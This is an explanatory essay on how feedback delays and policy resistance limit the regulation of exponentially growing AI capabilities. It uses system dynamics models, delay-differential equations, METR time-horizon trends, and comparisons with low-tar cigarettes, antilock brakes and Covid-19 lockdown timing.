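# Feedback delays and policy resistance in regulating fast-moving AI capabilities

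## Feedback, delay and policy resistance: the basic ideas

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) usually follows a sequence. A company releases a system with a new capability, and some of its uses cause harm. Somebody, perhaps a user or a journalist, detects the harm. A public authority decides that the harm calls for a rule and writes one. The rule takes effect and firms change their behaviour in response, so the situation is no longer the one the authority studied. The firms' new behaviour also affects which capabilities come out next and what harm they do, which makes the sequence a feedback loop. System dynamics is a method for studying such loops. It models a system as stocks, flows, feedback loops and delays, and simulates how the system behaves over time.

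Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), created system dynamics in the 1950s. During the Second World War, he had worked on servomechanisms, devices that measure how far they are from a target position and correct themselves. John Sterman (2002), in *System Dynamics*, describes the method as an outgrowth of that work and of control theory, applied to people and organisations as well as machines. Its central claim, as stated in *Modeling the dynamics of complex systems*, a paper from animal nutrition research, is that a system's internal structure produces its characteristic behaviour. When a market booms and crashes, a modeller using this method examines the feedback loops inside the market before looking for an outside shock. Sterman, who teaches the method at MIT, says that its simulations are not for predicting the future, and how far to trust them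 is disputed.

### Stocks, loops, delay and gain

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the number of AI systems in use. A flow is the rate at which a stock rises or falls, such as the number of systems released or withdrawn each month. In a bathtub, the water is the stock, and the tap and drain control the flows. People make mistakes even with this simple system. In *System Dynamics Modeling*, Sterman (2001) reports that graduate students at an elite business school scored an average of 46 per cent when asked to draw the water level from a graph of the two flows.

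It is easy to make the same mistake when judging a rule. Suppose firms release ten systems a month and withdraw two. If a rule halves releases, the stock of systems in use still grows by three a month, down from eight, even though the rule looks like a success. If harm depends on the size of that stock, harm keeps growing too.

A reinforcing loop is a chain of causes in which an increase in one quantity leads to a further increase in the same quantity. For example, a capable model attracts customers, and the developer spends their payments on more computing power to train a more capable model. Rivalry can work the same way. Sterman gives the example of the Cold War, when each side built more weapons in response to the other's new ones.

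A balancing loop is a chain of causes in which a rise in one quantity leads to pressure to reduce it. The regulatory chain, when it works, is a balancing loop because more harm leads to more detection, then to a rule, then to less harm. Firms have balancing loops too. When a rule cuts a firm's revenue below the level it wants, the firm will try to raise it again. Much of the difficulty of regulation comes from the regulator and the firm pushing the same quantity towards different goals.

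The dominant loop can also change over time. In Sterman's model of a new product, word of mouth dominates at first, as each adopter recruits others and sales grow exponentially. Growth reduces the number of people who have yet to buy, and when the adoption rate peaks, the balancing loop of market saturation becomes dominant. A regulator who responds before that point is responding to adoption that is still accelerating.

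Delay is the time between a change in the system and the response to it. A regulator's delay includes the time to detect a harm, the time to decide on a rule, and the time before the rule takes effect. If these take six, eighteen and twelve months, the rule takes effect three years after the harm began. If the number of systems in use grows by eight a month, it will have risen by 288 by then.

Gain is how strongly a regulator responds to a given gap between the actual and the desired state. Suppose 300 risky deployments are running, and the regulator wants to keep 100 of them. Every three months, a high-gain regulator removes half of the gap it sees, and a low-gain regulator removes a quarter of it. With up-to-date figures, both approach 100 smoothly. Now suppose the figures are three months old. The high-gain regulator takes the number from 300 to 200, then to 100, and then to 50, because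 it is still acting on a gap that it has already closed. It has shut down half of the deployments it wanted to keep. The low-gain regulator never overshoots, but after a year and a half it is still above its target. A stronger response therefore does not simply make up for a slow one, and the problem is worse when the quantity to be controlled is growing exponentially.

Real decision makers do overshoot this way. In the Beer Distribution Game, a classroom exercise about a single-product supply chain, players produce wild swings in inventory, and their average costs are ten times the optimum. Sterman cites research showing that people commonly ignore delays even when they know that the delays exist and what is in them.

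### Policy resistance and offset

Policy resistance is the tendency of an intervention to be, in Sterman's words, "defeated by the response of the system to the intervention itself". *The application of system dynamics modelling to environmental health decision-making and policy*, a review of environmental health research, uses the term more loosely to cover any policy that proves ineffective or whose unintended consequences create new problems or worsen the original one.

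Sterman describes four sources of policy resistance, one of which is unanticipated side effects. The environmental health review gives the example of wells in South East Asia, which people dug to avoid diarrhoea from dirty surface water. The wells exposed a huge population to arsenic in the groundwater, even though nobody was working against the policy. Similarly, a duty to report every AI incident could lengthen the detection delay if the reports swamped the office that reads them.

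Another source is other agents, who have their own goals and act to restore the balance the intervention upset. For example, if a legal duty applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, a developer may find a way to get similar performance from a little less.

Goals also shift with experience. Sterman summarises Rogelio Oliva's study of a large commercial bank, where staff gave each customer less time whenever the workload peaked. These shortcuts gradually became normal, without anyone having to decide to lower the standard. Managers tend to see such reductions as productivity gains and cut resources, which makes the next peak worse. A regulator's standard could slip similarly if the number of incidents that caused alarm in the first year was treated as normal by the third.

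The remaining source is time delay, which causes overshoot and also makes learning harder. A rule's early results can look good, but its later results may be quite different. Political leaders seem poorly prepared for any of this. According to Sterman, studies that mapped how leaders reason about cause and effect found virtually no feedback loops in their thinking. The leaders considered only a decision and its likely consequences.

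How much resistance a rule meets is a question of degree, so it helps to have a number for it. The direct effect of a rule is the change it would bring if nobody altered their behaviour. The offset is the share of that direct effect that the adaptation of firms and others undoes:

offset = 1 − (actual change ÷ direct effect)

Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harmful incidents a year, and a new rule would cut them to 600 if firms otherwise carried on as before. The rule's direct effect is a reduction of 400 incidents a year.

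- **Partial offset:** firms adapt in ways that bring back 100 incidents. The total settles at 700, and the offset is 25 per cent.
- **Full offset:** adaptation brings back all 400. The total is 1,000 again, and the offset is 100 per cent.
- **Backfire:** adaptation adds 500. The total rises to 1,100, which is worse than with no rule, and the offset is 125 per cent.

Road-safety researchers have a similar scale. The traffic-safety site Science Serving Society defines a feedback term *f*, which is 0 when a safety measure has the effect expected from its engineering and −1 when it has no effect. The offset is *f* with the sign reversed. The offset can be negative if people respond to a rule by doing more than it requires.

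Nobody observes the direct effect in the formula, because people never leave their behaviour unchanged, so researchers have to estimate it. Cigarettes are an unusually good case for study because a machine provides the estimate.

### Low-tar cigarettes

Manufacturers make a "light" cigarette mainly by punching tiny holes in the paper around the filter, which let in air that dilutes the smoke. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco* (Winnall, Haynes and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard smoking machine, which draws a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute and leaves the holes open, so its readings for tar and nicotine fall. But a smoker wants a certain dose of nicotine. When the dose drops, the smoker takes bigger or more frequent puffs, or covers the holes with fingers or lips, often without noticing, until the dose is back near its usual level. This is a balancing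 loop whose goal is the dose the smoker craves. Tar intake also rises back, because the smoker inhales tar along with the nicotine.

Nakazawa, Shigeta and Ozasa (2004), in *Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake*, measured the extent of this compensation by testing the urine of 458 Japanese male smokers for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. The strongest group of brands averaged 1.1 milligrams of nicotine on the packet and the weakest 0.1, a difference of 91 per cent. Men who smoked the weakest brands had only 47 per cent less cotinine than those who smoked the strongest, so they had offset about 48 per cent of the reduction in labelled nicotine. Both groups smoked roughly 24 cigarettes a day, so the compensation must have come from how the men smoked each one.

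The offset varied widely around the average, from about 25 per cent among men with low nicotine dependence to about 84 per cent among the heavily dependent. The men with the strongest reason to resist the change undid most of it, and the same seems likely to hold for firms. One weakness of the study is that it compared men who had chosen different brands instead of following the same men through a switch, and those on the weakest brands were closer to quitting.

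Sterman goes further and lists low-tar cigarettes as a case of backfire, in which smokers take in more carcinogens and carbon monoxide than before. The nicotine figures don't show backfire, even for the most dependent men, although Nakazawa and colleagues think deeper inhalation may have raised those men's exposure to other poisons. Winnall and colleagues review evidence that switching to low-tar cigarettes did not improve smokers' health, which suggests that the offset was close to full. The same product can therefore have an offset of a half or of nearly one, depending on whether researchers measure nicotine or disease.

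The manufacturers adapted as well. Australia ended the use of words such as "light" and "mild" in 2006, and the industry switched to "smooth" and "fine" and kept the pack colours that smokers associated with each strength. Plain packaging removed the colours in 2012, but their names stayed in the brand names. When Winnall and colleagues tested 24 products bought in 2023, "gold" cigarettes still had more filter ventilation than "red" ones. In a more realistic machine test, with 55-millilitre puffs every 30 seconds and the ventilation holes blocked, tar readings were 268 per cent higher than on the standard test, and the link between ventilation and tar disappeared. A new Australian law bans the colour names too, about seventeen years after the first change.

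A rule about nicotine can still work. Light cigarettes contain a normal amount of nicotine, and smokers only have to work a little harder to get it. *A review of the evidence on cigarettes with reduced addictiveness potential* (Donny and White, 2022) covers trials of cigarettes whose tobacco contains very little nicotine. After six weeks of one trial, smokers on the lowest doses smoked 25 to 40 per cent fewer cigarettes a day than those on normal cigarettes. Any extra puffing faded after the first few cigarettes. Some smokers in the trials also smoked ordinary cigarettes on the side, which could have hidden some compensation, but studies that kept participants on a closed ward found no sign of it either. A moderate cut in nicotine content may still lead to compensation. The size of the offset therefore depends on the design of the rule, especially on whether it changes the thing that matters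 or only a measurement that usually goes with it.

### Antilock brakes

Antilock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. The feedback argument is that drivers accept a certain amount of risk in exchange for a quicker journey, so when better brakes lower the risk at a given speed, some drivers drive faster or more aggressively, which raises the risk back towards its old level.

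Crash records only partly fit this account. The US road-safety agency NHTSA analysed data from 1995 to 2007 and found that antilock brakes had close to zero net effect on involvement in fatal crashes. Fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 9 per cent. Non-fatal crashes fell by 6 per cent for cars and 8 per cent for light trucks, according to Consumer Reports' *Government study confirms ABS effectiveness, but mysteries linger* (2009). The offset looks roughly complete for deaths and partial for other crashes.

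Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, used data on individual drivers and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have these devices, which should have made the devices look more effective than they are. The paper concluded that drivers trade the added safety for faster trips.

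But that conclusion is inferred from crashes, whereas the cigarette researchers directly measured what smokers took in. Drivers may instead have used the brakes wrongly. The NHTSA analysis starts in 1995, when public campaigns on how to use them correctly began. Training would shrink the offset if misuse caused it, but not if drivers were choosing to drive faster. In that case, a regulator would have to address speed itself.

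### Five views on regulating AI

Proposals for regulating fast-moving AI differ largely in which part of the feedback loop they would change. Some people want authorities to act earlier and respond faster, so that less accumulates during the delay. Others would wait and learn, because a rule written before anyone understands the harm may well miss it and be hard to undo. A more selective approach would sanction firms only when competition pushes them into unsafe behaviour. Another would limit the speed of all firms, on the argument that competitors who remain free to race will use any gain in safety to go faster, much as drivers may have done with better brakes. Finally, some want rules that adjust themselves or apply before any harm occurs, so that a regulator does not have to repeat the whole process of detection and decision each time a new capability appears.

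## How much delay a regulator can tolerate when capabilities grow exponentially

Most of these proposals have to work despite some delay. How much delay a regulator can tolerate depends on whether the quantity it wants to control grows on its own. If it doesn't, a patient regulator can cope with almost any delay. If it grows exponentially, there is a maximum delay beyond which no response, however strong, can bring it under control. In the simplest model, this limit is a little under one and a half times the time the quantity takes to double.

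### A quantity that does not grow by itself

Let x be the gap between the actual and the desired state, such as the number of risky deployments above a regulator's target. Suppose that only the regulator changes x, and that its figures are out of date by a delay T:

dx/dt = −k·x(t − T)

The left side is the rate at which the gap changes. On the right, x(t − T) is the gap as it stood one delay ago, and k is the gain, the fraction of that old gap that the regulator removes per unit of time. The mathematician Richard Bertram, in *Delay-Differential Equations*, a set of university lecture notes, shows that the outcome depends only on k multiplied by T:

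- Up to kT = 1/e, or about 0.37, the gap shrinks smoothly to zero.
- Between 1/e and π/2, or about 1.57, the gap overshoots zero and swings back and forth, but the swings die away.
- Beyond π/2, each swing is larger than the last.

These limits follow from trying a solution of the form e^(λt), which shrinks over time if λ is negative. Putting it into the equation gives λ = −k·e^(−λT). The gap can decline smoothly only if a real λ satisfies this, which requires kT to be at most 1/e. Above that, every λ is complex, so the gap oscillates. At kT = π/2 the swings stay the same size, and a full cycle lasts exactly four delays. The regulator then makes its strongest correction, which is a response to the peak, just as the gap returns to zero.

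Both regulators in the earlier example used figures that were three months old. The first removed a quarter of the gap every three months, which gives a kT of 0.25, below the first limit. The second removed half of the gap in the same time, which gives a kT of 0.5, above that limit, so only the second regulator overshoots.

A slow regulator can always stay within the limits by correcting less of the gap at a time. With a three-year delay, correction stays smooth if k is no more than about 12 per cent a year. At that rate the gap closes slowly, with 63 per cent remaining after three years, 33 per cent after six and 16 per cent after nine. A regulator that tried to correct more than 52 per cent a year with the same delay would cause growing swings, with each cycle lasting about twelve years.

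Clinical data on breathing fit this kind of mathematics. In Cheyne–Stokes breathing, a few deep breaths alternate with a few shallow ones. The brain stem adjusts breathing to the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, but only after a delay, which Bertram puts at 18 to 30 seconds. Patients who breathe this way fall in the range where the model predicts oscillation. The breathing equation also has an undelayed term that steadies the carbon dioxide level, because the gas passes from the lungs into the body's stores at once. The equation for a quantity that grows by itself has an undelayed term too, but with the opposite sign, so it pushes the quantity further from equilibrium.

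### A capacity and its limiter

One small system dynamics model of AI governance, from 2026 and part of a much larger one, has only two stocks. Capacity, C, is how much AI systems can do. The limiter, L, is how much of that capacity rules and safeguards can hold in check. The unchecked part, C − L, makes capacity grow, and it also provokes the response that builds up the limiter. Written as equations, the model is:

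dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = b(C − L)

Here a is the growth rate of capacity when nothing limits it, and b is the strength of the reaction. If G stands for the gap C − L, subtracting the second equation from the first gives dG/dt = (a − b)G. The ratio of b to a therefore decides what happens:

- If b is smaller than a, the gap grows exponentially, and so does capacity.
- If b equals a, the gap stays the same and capacity rises in a straight line.
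- If b is larger than a, the gap closes and capacity levels off.

The other numbers affect only how long this takes and how high capacity goes, but capacity can rise a lot even when the regulator wins in the model's sense. Starting from a capacity of 100 and no limiter, capacity levels off at 200 if b is twice a, but at 1,100 if b is only a tenth larger than a.

The subtraction is the most doubtful step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines a similar gap between capability and control, but warns that the two have no common scale. It adds that a widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate, since safeguards may have been stronger than necessary to begin with.

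### Adding a delay to the limiter

In the model above, the limiter responds at once. What follows is an original calculation that makes it respond to the gap as it stood a time T ago, so that dL/dt = b·G(t − T). The gap then obeys:

dG/dt = a·G − b·G(t − T)

This is a standard form, which the textbook chapter *Delay Differential Equations* also analyses. The first term is growth that happens now, and the second is a response to the past. At the boundary between shrinking and growing swings, the gap repeats a steady cycle with some frequency ω. Putting such a cycle into the equation gives cos(ωT) = a/b and ω = √(b² − a²). The gap therefore closes only if b is larger than a and

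T < arccos(a/b) ÷ √(b² − a²)

where arccos(a/b) is the angle, in radians, whose cosine is a/b. The right side is largest when b is barely above a, where it comes close to 1/a without reaching it. A quantity that grows at rate a doubles in a time of 0.693/a, so 1/a is 1.44 doubling times.

With a doubling time of six months, the ceiling on the delay is 8.7 months. If b is twice a, it falls to 5.2 months. Suppose b is twice a, the gap starts at 100, and the first response comes one delay later. With a three-month delay, the gap reaches 141 before the first response, closes just before the end of the first year, overshoots to about −20 and then settles. With a six-month delay, the gap doubles to 200 before the first response. After two years it is about −280, meaning that restraint far exceeds the capacity being restrained, and after three and a half years it is back up to nearly 400.

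### Why a stronger reaction cannot rescue a late one

The table shows which values of b close the gap when capacity doubles every six months.

| Delay | Closes the gap smoothly | Closes it after some swings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | a to 3.6a | 3.6a to 13a |
| 3 months | a to 1.5a | 1.5a to 3.9a |
| 6 months | a to 1.06a | 1.06a to 1.7a |
| 8 months | barely above a | up to 1.12a |
| 9 months or more | none | none |

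If the reaction strength b is below the growth rate a, the gap keeps growing. If b is too high, the regulator overshoots, because it goes on adding restraint for a whole delay after the gap has closed. Once it notices, it relaxes for too long and the gap reopens. A longer delay lowers the upper limit on b but leaves the lower limit at a. When the delay reaches 1/a, the two limits meet and no value of b works.

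A slow regulator could respond less strongly if the regulated quantity were not growing, but when capabilities grow exponentially, a response weaker than the growth rate a lets the gap keep growing.

Since changing b does not help, the regulator has to shorten the delay or slow the growth. The longest tolerable delay is proportional to the doubling time, so a policy that made capacity take twice as long to double would also double the tolerable delay. With a three-year delay, a regulator could keep control only if capacity took more than 25 months to double. If it doubled every six months, the gap would grow to 64 times its original size before the first response arrived.

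### Doubling times in 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows more slowly, doubling every nine months.

The main source on the length of tasks that AI can complete is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its measure, the time horizon. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, by paying skilled people to attempt most of them. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve of success rate against task length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon therefore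 describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works.

Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, with signs of faster recent growth. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Applying the formula to these figures gives the following ceilings.

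| Quantity | Doubling time | Ceiling on the delay | Ceiling if b = 2a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can complete | 4 months | 5.8 months | 3.5 months |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5.2 months | 7.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 9 months | 13.0 months | 7.9 months |

The ceiling depends on how fast a quantity grows, not on how large it already is, and the growth of the time horizon is better established than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, which would shift the 5.8-month ceiling by about half a month. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

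A steady doubling time does not necessarily mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compares how long tasks take people with how difficult they are for AI models, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take people between two and thirty minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier for a model than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

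METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's benchmark with figures on work inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If Naam is right, the 5.8-month ceiling is too strict for that kind of work.

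Growth could also be speeding up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) covers METR's study of the AI company Anthropic. METR thought that AI itself had probably caused much of the acceleration, but had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check this conclusion. The 1.9-fold figure describes a benchmark score, so it does not translate directly into a doubling time. If an exponential growth rate did rise by the same factor, a ceiling of 8.7 months on tolerable delay would drop to 4.6, and a regulator whose delay had been tolerable could lose control without becoming any slower.

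### Acting on a forecast

A regulator might compensate for the delay by basing each rule on a forecast of the gap on the day the rule takes effect. If the forecast is always right, the delay drops out of the equation and the gap again follows dG/dt = (a − b)G. The ceiling disappears, and any b above a shrinks the gap.

The estimate has to include the effect of rules that are already on their way. If the regulator instead only scales up its old figure for the growth since then, it will double that figure when the delay and the doubling time are both six months. This has the same effect as doubling b, so a reaction of 1.5a, which would have closed the gap, becomes 3a. That is well above the limit of 1.7a for a six-month delay, so the swings grow. The research Sterman cites on people who ignore what is already in a delay suggests that regulators could easily make this mistake.

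Even a forecast that counts every pending rule starts from imperfect data. By the time a rule takes effect, an error in the starting figure has grown by a factor of 2^(T/D), where T is the delay and D is the doubling time. An error of 5 units becomes 10 after one doubling time and 320 after six.

Suppose that b is twice a and that the forecast is always too low by the same amount. The gap then settles at twice that amount instead of at zero. If the regulator knows the growth rate exactly but has a starting error of 5 units, a delay of one doubling time leaves a permanent gap of 20 units, and a delay of two leaves 40. Forecasting removes the ceiling on delay, but each further doubling time of delay doubles the permanent gap.

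An error in the estimated growth rate compounds over time. Over three years, a quantity that doubles every six months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every four months grows 512-fold. Both doubling times are close to published estimates for AI time horizons. If a regulator planned for the slower rate and the faster one proved correct, it would underestimate the time horizon after three years by a factor of eight.

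A careful forecast can go wrong quickly. In mid-January 2026, the best model on METR's tasks had a time horizon of about five hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, somewhat above the long-run trend. By early March, a newer model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast looked much too low. So two months into the year, Cotra doubted the assumed growth rate and had only a rough estimate of the starting point, and a regulator needs both to make a forecast.

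### What the linear model leaves out

The model treats harm and regulation as continuous, but a regulator often learns of a harm from a single incident, and incidents come at random. Suppose that serious incidents start at a rate of one every two years, and that the rate doubles every six months along with capacity. The expected number in the first year is about 1.1, but there is a one-in-three chance that none happens, even though capacity quadruples in that time. The regulator may therefore see no incidents during a year in which the model assumes it is already reacting to a small but growing signal.

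Rules also arrive in steps, which can help the regulator. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the time between important changes to AI systems with the time needed to assess and respond to them. They argue that safeguards have not necessarily failed when the response takes longer, because existing restrictions may already cover the change. A developer can also hold back a system until the response is ready. The capabilities people actually use then grow no faster than the regulator can respond, so the ceiling no longer applies.

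The model is also unrealistic when the gap is negative, because capacity then shrinks as easily as it grew. A regulator can take a product off the market, but the knowledge of how to build it remains, and so do any copies that people have downloaded. In reality, the large negative swings in the six-month example would look more like a period of pointless restriction followed by renewed growth from a high level.

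Nothing grows exponentially for ever, and saturation changes the arithmetic. In 1948 the ecologist G. E. Hutchinson wrote an equation for a population whose growth slows as it approaches a limit K, but with a delay:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N(t − T)/K)

Bertram shows that the population settles at K as long as rT is below π/2. Above that, it keeps oscillating in a stable cycle with bounded swings. If a regulator's rules worked like Hutchinson's limit, slowing the growth rate in proportion to how close capacity was to a target, the longest tolerable delay would be 2.3 doubling times instead of 1.44, or 13.6 months with a six-month doubling time. The exact maximum therefore depends on how a rule acts on growth, but in both models it is a small number of doubling times.

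Physical limits might also slow growth before a regulator does. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Training runs would reach that length around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and the ceiling on the regulator's delay would rise from 7.5 to 9.4 months. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

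The hardest problem is deciding whether C stands for compute, capability or harm, which need not grow in the same way. Training compute has grown exponentially, but Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen linearly, by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no scale for AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. If so, the question of whether capability is growing exponentially has no definite answer.

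Whether there is a ceiling on tolerable delay depends on the scale used to measure capability. If capability rises by a fixed number of points a year, c, then the gap obeys dG/dt = c − b·G(t − T). A slow regulator can again react gently, and the gap settles at c/b. With a three-year delay and the fastest smooth reaction, growth of 14 points a year would leave a permanent gap of about 114 points, or eight years of progress, which may be unacceptable but doesn't keep growing.

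A regulator ultimately cares about harm, which also depends on how many people use a system and what it has permission to do. If the harm from AI doubled every two years, the ceiling on delay would be almost 35 months, even if training compute doubled every 5.2 months. If harm grew faster than training compute, for instance because each new capability allowed several kinds of misuse at once, the ceiling would be lower than the 7.5 months for compute.

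## The case for acting earlier and responding faster

Harm accumulates while a regulator prepares its response, and when the rate of harm is growing, most of it comes near the end of the delay. Suppose that an AI product starts out causing ten incidents a month, that the rate doubles every six months, and that a rule stops the incidents after three years. By then the product will have caused about 5,450 incidents. If the rule had taken two years, the total would have been about 1,300, so saving one year avoids 76 per cent of the harm. If the rate had stayed at ten a month, saving a year would have avoided only a third. Only about 260 incidents occur in the first year, which makes waiting seem less harmful than it is.

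In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. According to *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026), Amodei wants the US government to require tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems.

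In the arithmetic above, a year saved on detection, on the decision or on implementation has the same effect. Supporters of acting early also argue that an early response can be milder than a late one, and that by the time a late one arrives, the problem may be built into the technology. In Taeyoon Kim's model in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026), a year saved before a law enters into force is worth about twice as much as a year saved in putting it into practice.

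### Evidence from epidemics

Some of the best data on delay under exponential growth come from Covid-19. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, fitted a model of transmission in England to records of deaths, hospital admissions, virus tests and blood surveys, then varied the date of the first national lockdown in the model. It estimated 48,600 first-wave deaths with the actual date, 25,600 (95 per cent interval 15,900 to 38,400) with a lockdown a week earlier, and 132,800 (91,900 to 180,700) with a lockdown a week later.

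Keeping the lockdown for two more weeks would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by early December. Starting it one week earlier would therefore have prevented almost three times as many deaths as extending it by two weeks. However, Knock and colleagues point out that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures.

Acting early might also have meant less restriction overall. In simulations from *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, starting England's lockdown a week earlier reduced confirmed cases by 74 per cent and shortened the full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

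But a fast response can still be too weak. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* (Dehning, Zierenberg et al., 2020) estimated the effect of three rounds of restrictions in Germany in March 2020. After the authorities cancelled large events, the growth rate of infections fell from about 30 per cent a day to 12 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent after they closed schools and many shops, but infections were still growing exponentially. Only the third round, a ban on most contact between people, made the growth rate negative.

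The comparison with AI has limits. Governments in 2020 knew of a measure that would work and could see within weeks whether it was working. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how fast harm from AI is growing, and firms can lobby against a rule or redesign a product to avoid it.

### Opportunities that close

Another argument for early action is that technical and political choices become harder to change over time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, supports this argument with historical cases, starting with the internet. The internet's designers wrote its basic protocols for a small community of users who trusted each other. Researchers warned about its security long before 1988, when a student named Robert Morris released a program meant to count the machines on the network. The program copied itself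 out of control and reached 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. The authorities prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses were still there when the network became commercial and far more organisations depended on it.

Tobacco companies lengthened the delay themselves. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the companies' own research confirmed it while they stressed doubt in public. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on the packet, which the companies had lobbied for in place of anything stronger. Energy companies similarly played down their own forecasts of global warming. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Stern Review, a British government study, which estimated that cutting emissions would cost about 1 per cent of world output a year and failing to act would cost 5 to 20 per cent.

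They conclude that governments can act on models and simulations before anyone observes harm, much as nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. Most of their recommendations are for gathering evidence: disclosure by developers, outside testing, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. They take no position on any particular law.

The historical cases support gathering evidence early more strongly than they support early restrictions. Besides the three main cases, the report covers pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as examples of regulation that worked. In all six cases, action either came too late or turned out well, so they can't show how often an early rule is a mistake.

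### Kim's two curves

Kim's model tries to put a number on the value of starting early. It has one S-shaped curve for the spread of generative AI and another for the coverage of the institutions that govern it, and both run from 0 to 1:

S(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.386(t − 1)))

I(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(4.394/D)(t − (L + D/2))))

Here S is the technology, I is the institutions, and t is the number of years since OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. A growth rate of 1.386 means doubling every six months, a pace Kim takes from estimates of training compute. The technology curve reaches its halfway point after one year.

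L is the time from ChatGPT's launch until the European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, or 1.67 years. D is the length of the rollout, the two years from then until the Act was due to apply generally. Kim assumes coverage is 10 per cent at the start of the rollout and 90 per cent at the end, so the institutions reach their halfway point at L + D/2, or 2.67 years after the launch.

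The "total social burden" is the area between the curves over 15 years, counting only the time when the technology is ahead. A gap of 1 that lasts a year adds 1 to the burden. The first three rows of the table are Kim's scenarios, and the others apply the same formula to different dates.

| Scenario | L (years) | D (years) | Burden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.67 | 2 | 1.511 | – |
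| Start a year earlier | 0.67 | 2 | 0.541 | −64.2% |
| Halve the rollout | 1.67 | 1 | 1.053 | −30.3% |
| Start half a year earlier | 1.17 | 2 | 1.016 | −32.7% |
| Lengthen the rollout to 3.33 years | 1.67 | 3.33 | 2.183 | +44.5% |
| Lengthen the rollout to 4 years | 1.67 | 4 | 2.525 | +67.1% |

Starting a year earlier helps a little over twice as much as shortening the rollout by a year. Kim therefore advises governments to introduce preliminary measures quickly, perhaps guidelines, instead of waiting for a perfect law. Kim warns that the percentages illustrate a structural tendency and are not precise predictions, because the model rests on theoretical assumptions rather than extensive historical data.

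### Where the two-to-one advantage comes from

The advantage follows from how Kim defines the halfway point. The area between two complete S-curves equals the distance between their midpoints, which is 1.67 years in the baseline. Counting only from ChatGPT's launch removes another 0.16, so the burden is close to

L + D/2 − 1.16

Taking a year off L lowers this by 1, and taking a year off D lowers it by a half. Kim presents the simulation as confirming the advantage of an early start, but the simulation uses the same midpoint formula, so it could hardly have produced a different result. Starting the law only half a year earlier moves the midpoint exactly as far as halving the rollout does, and it reduces the burden by 32.7 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for halving the rollout. The small difference arises because a quick rollout soon raises coverage above the technology curve, where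 extra coverage no longer counts.

Simulations by Dehning and colleagues independently support the idea that the midpoint of a phase-in matters most. Whether restrictions were phased in over one, seven or fourteen days, case numbers were similar as long as the change was centred on the same date. Moving that date by five days changed the total more than threefold.

The midpoint isn't at L + D/2 for every law, though. If all of a law's duties began on the last day of the rollout, cutting a year from either L or D would reduce the burden by 38 per cent, so starting early would have no advantage over finishing early. The AI Act falls between these two cases because its duties apply in stages.

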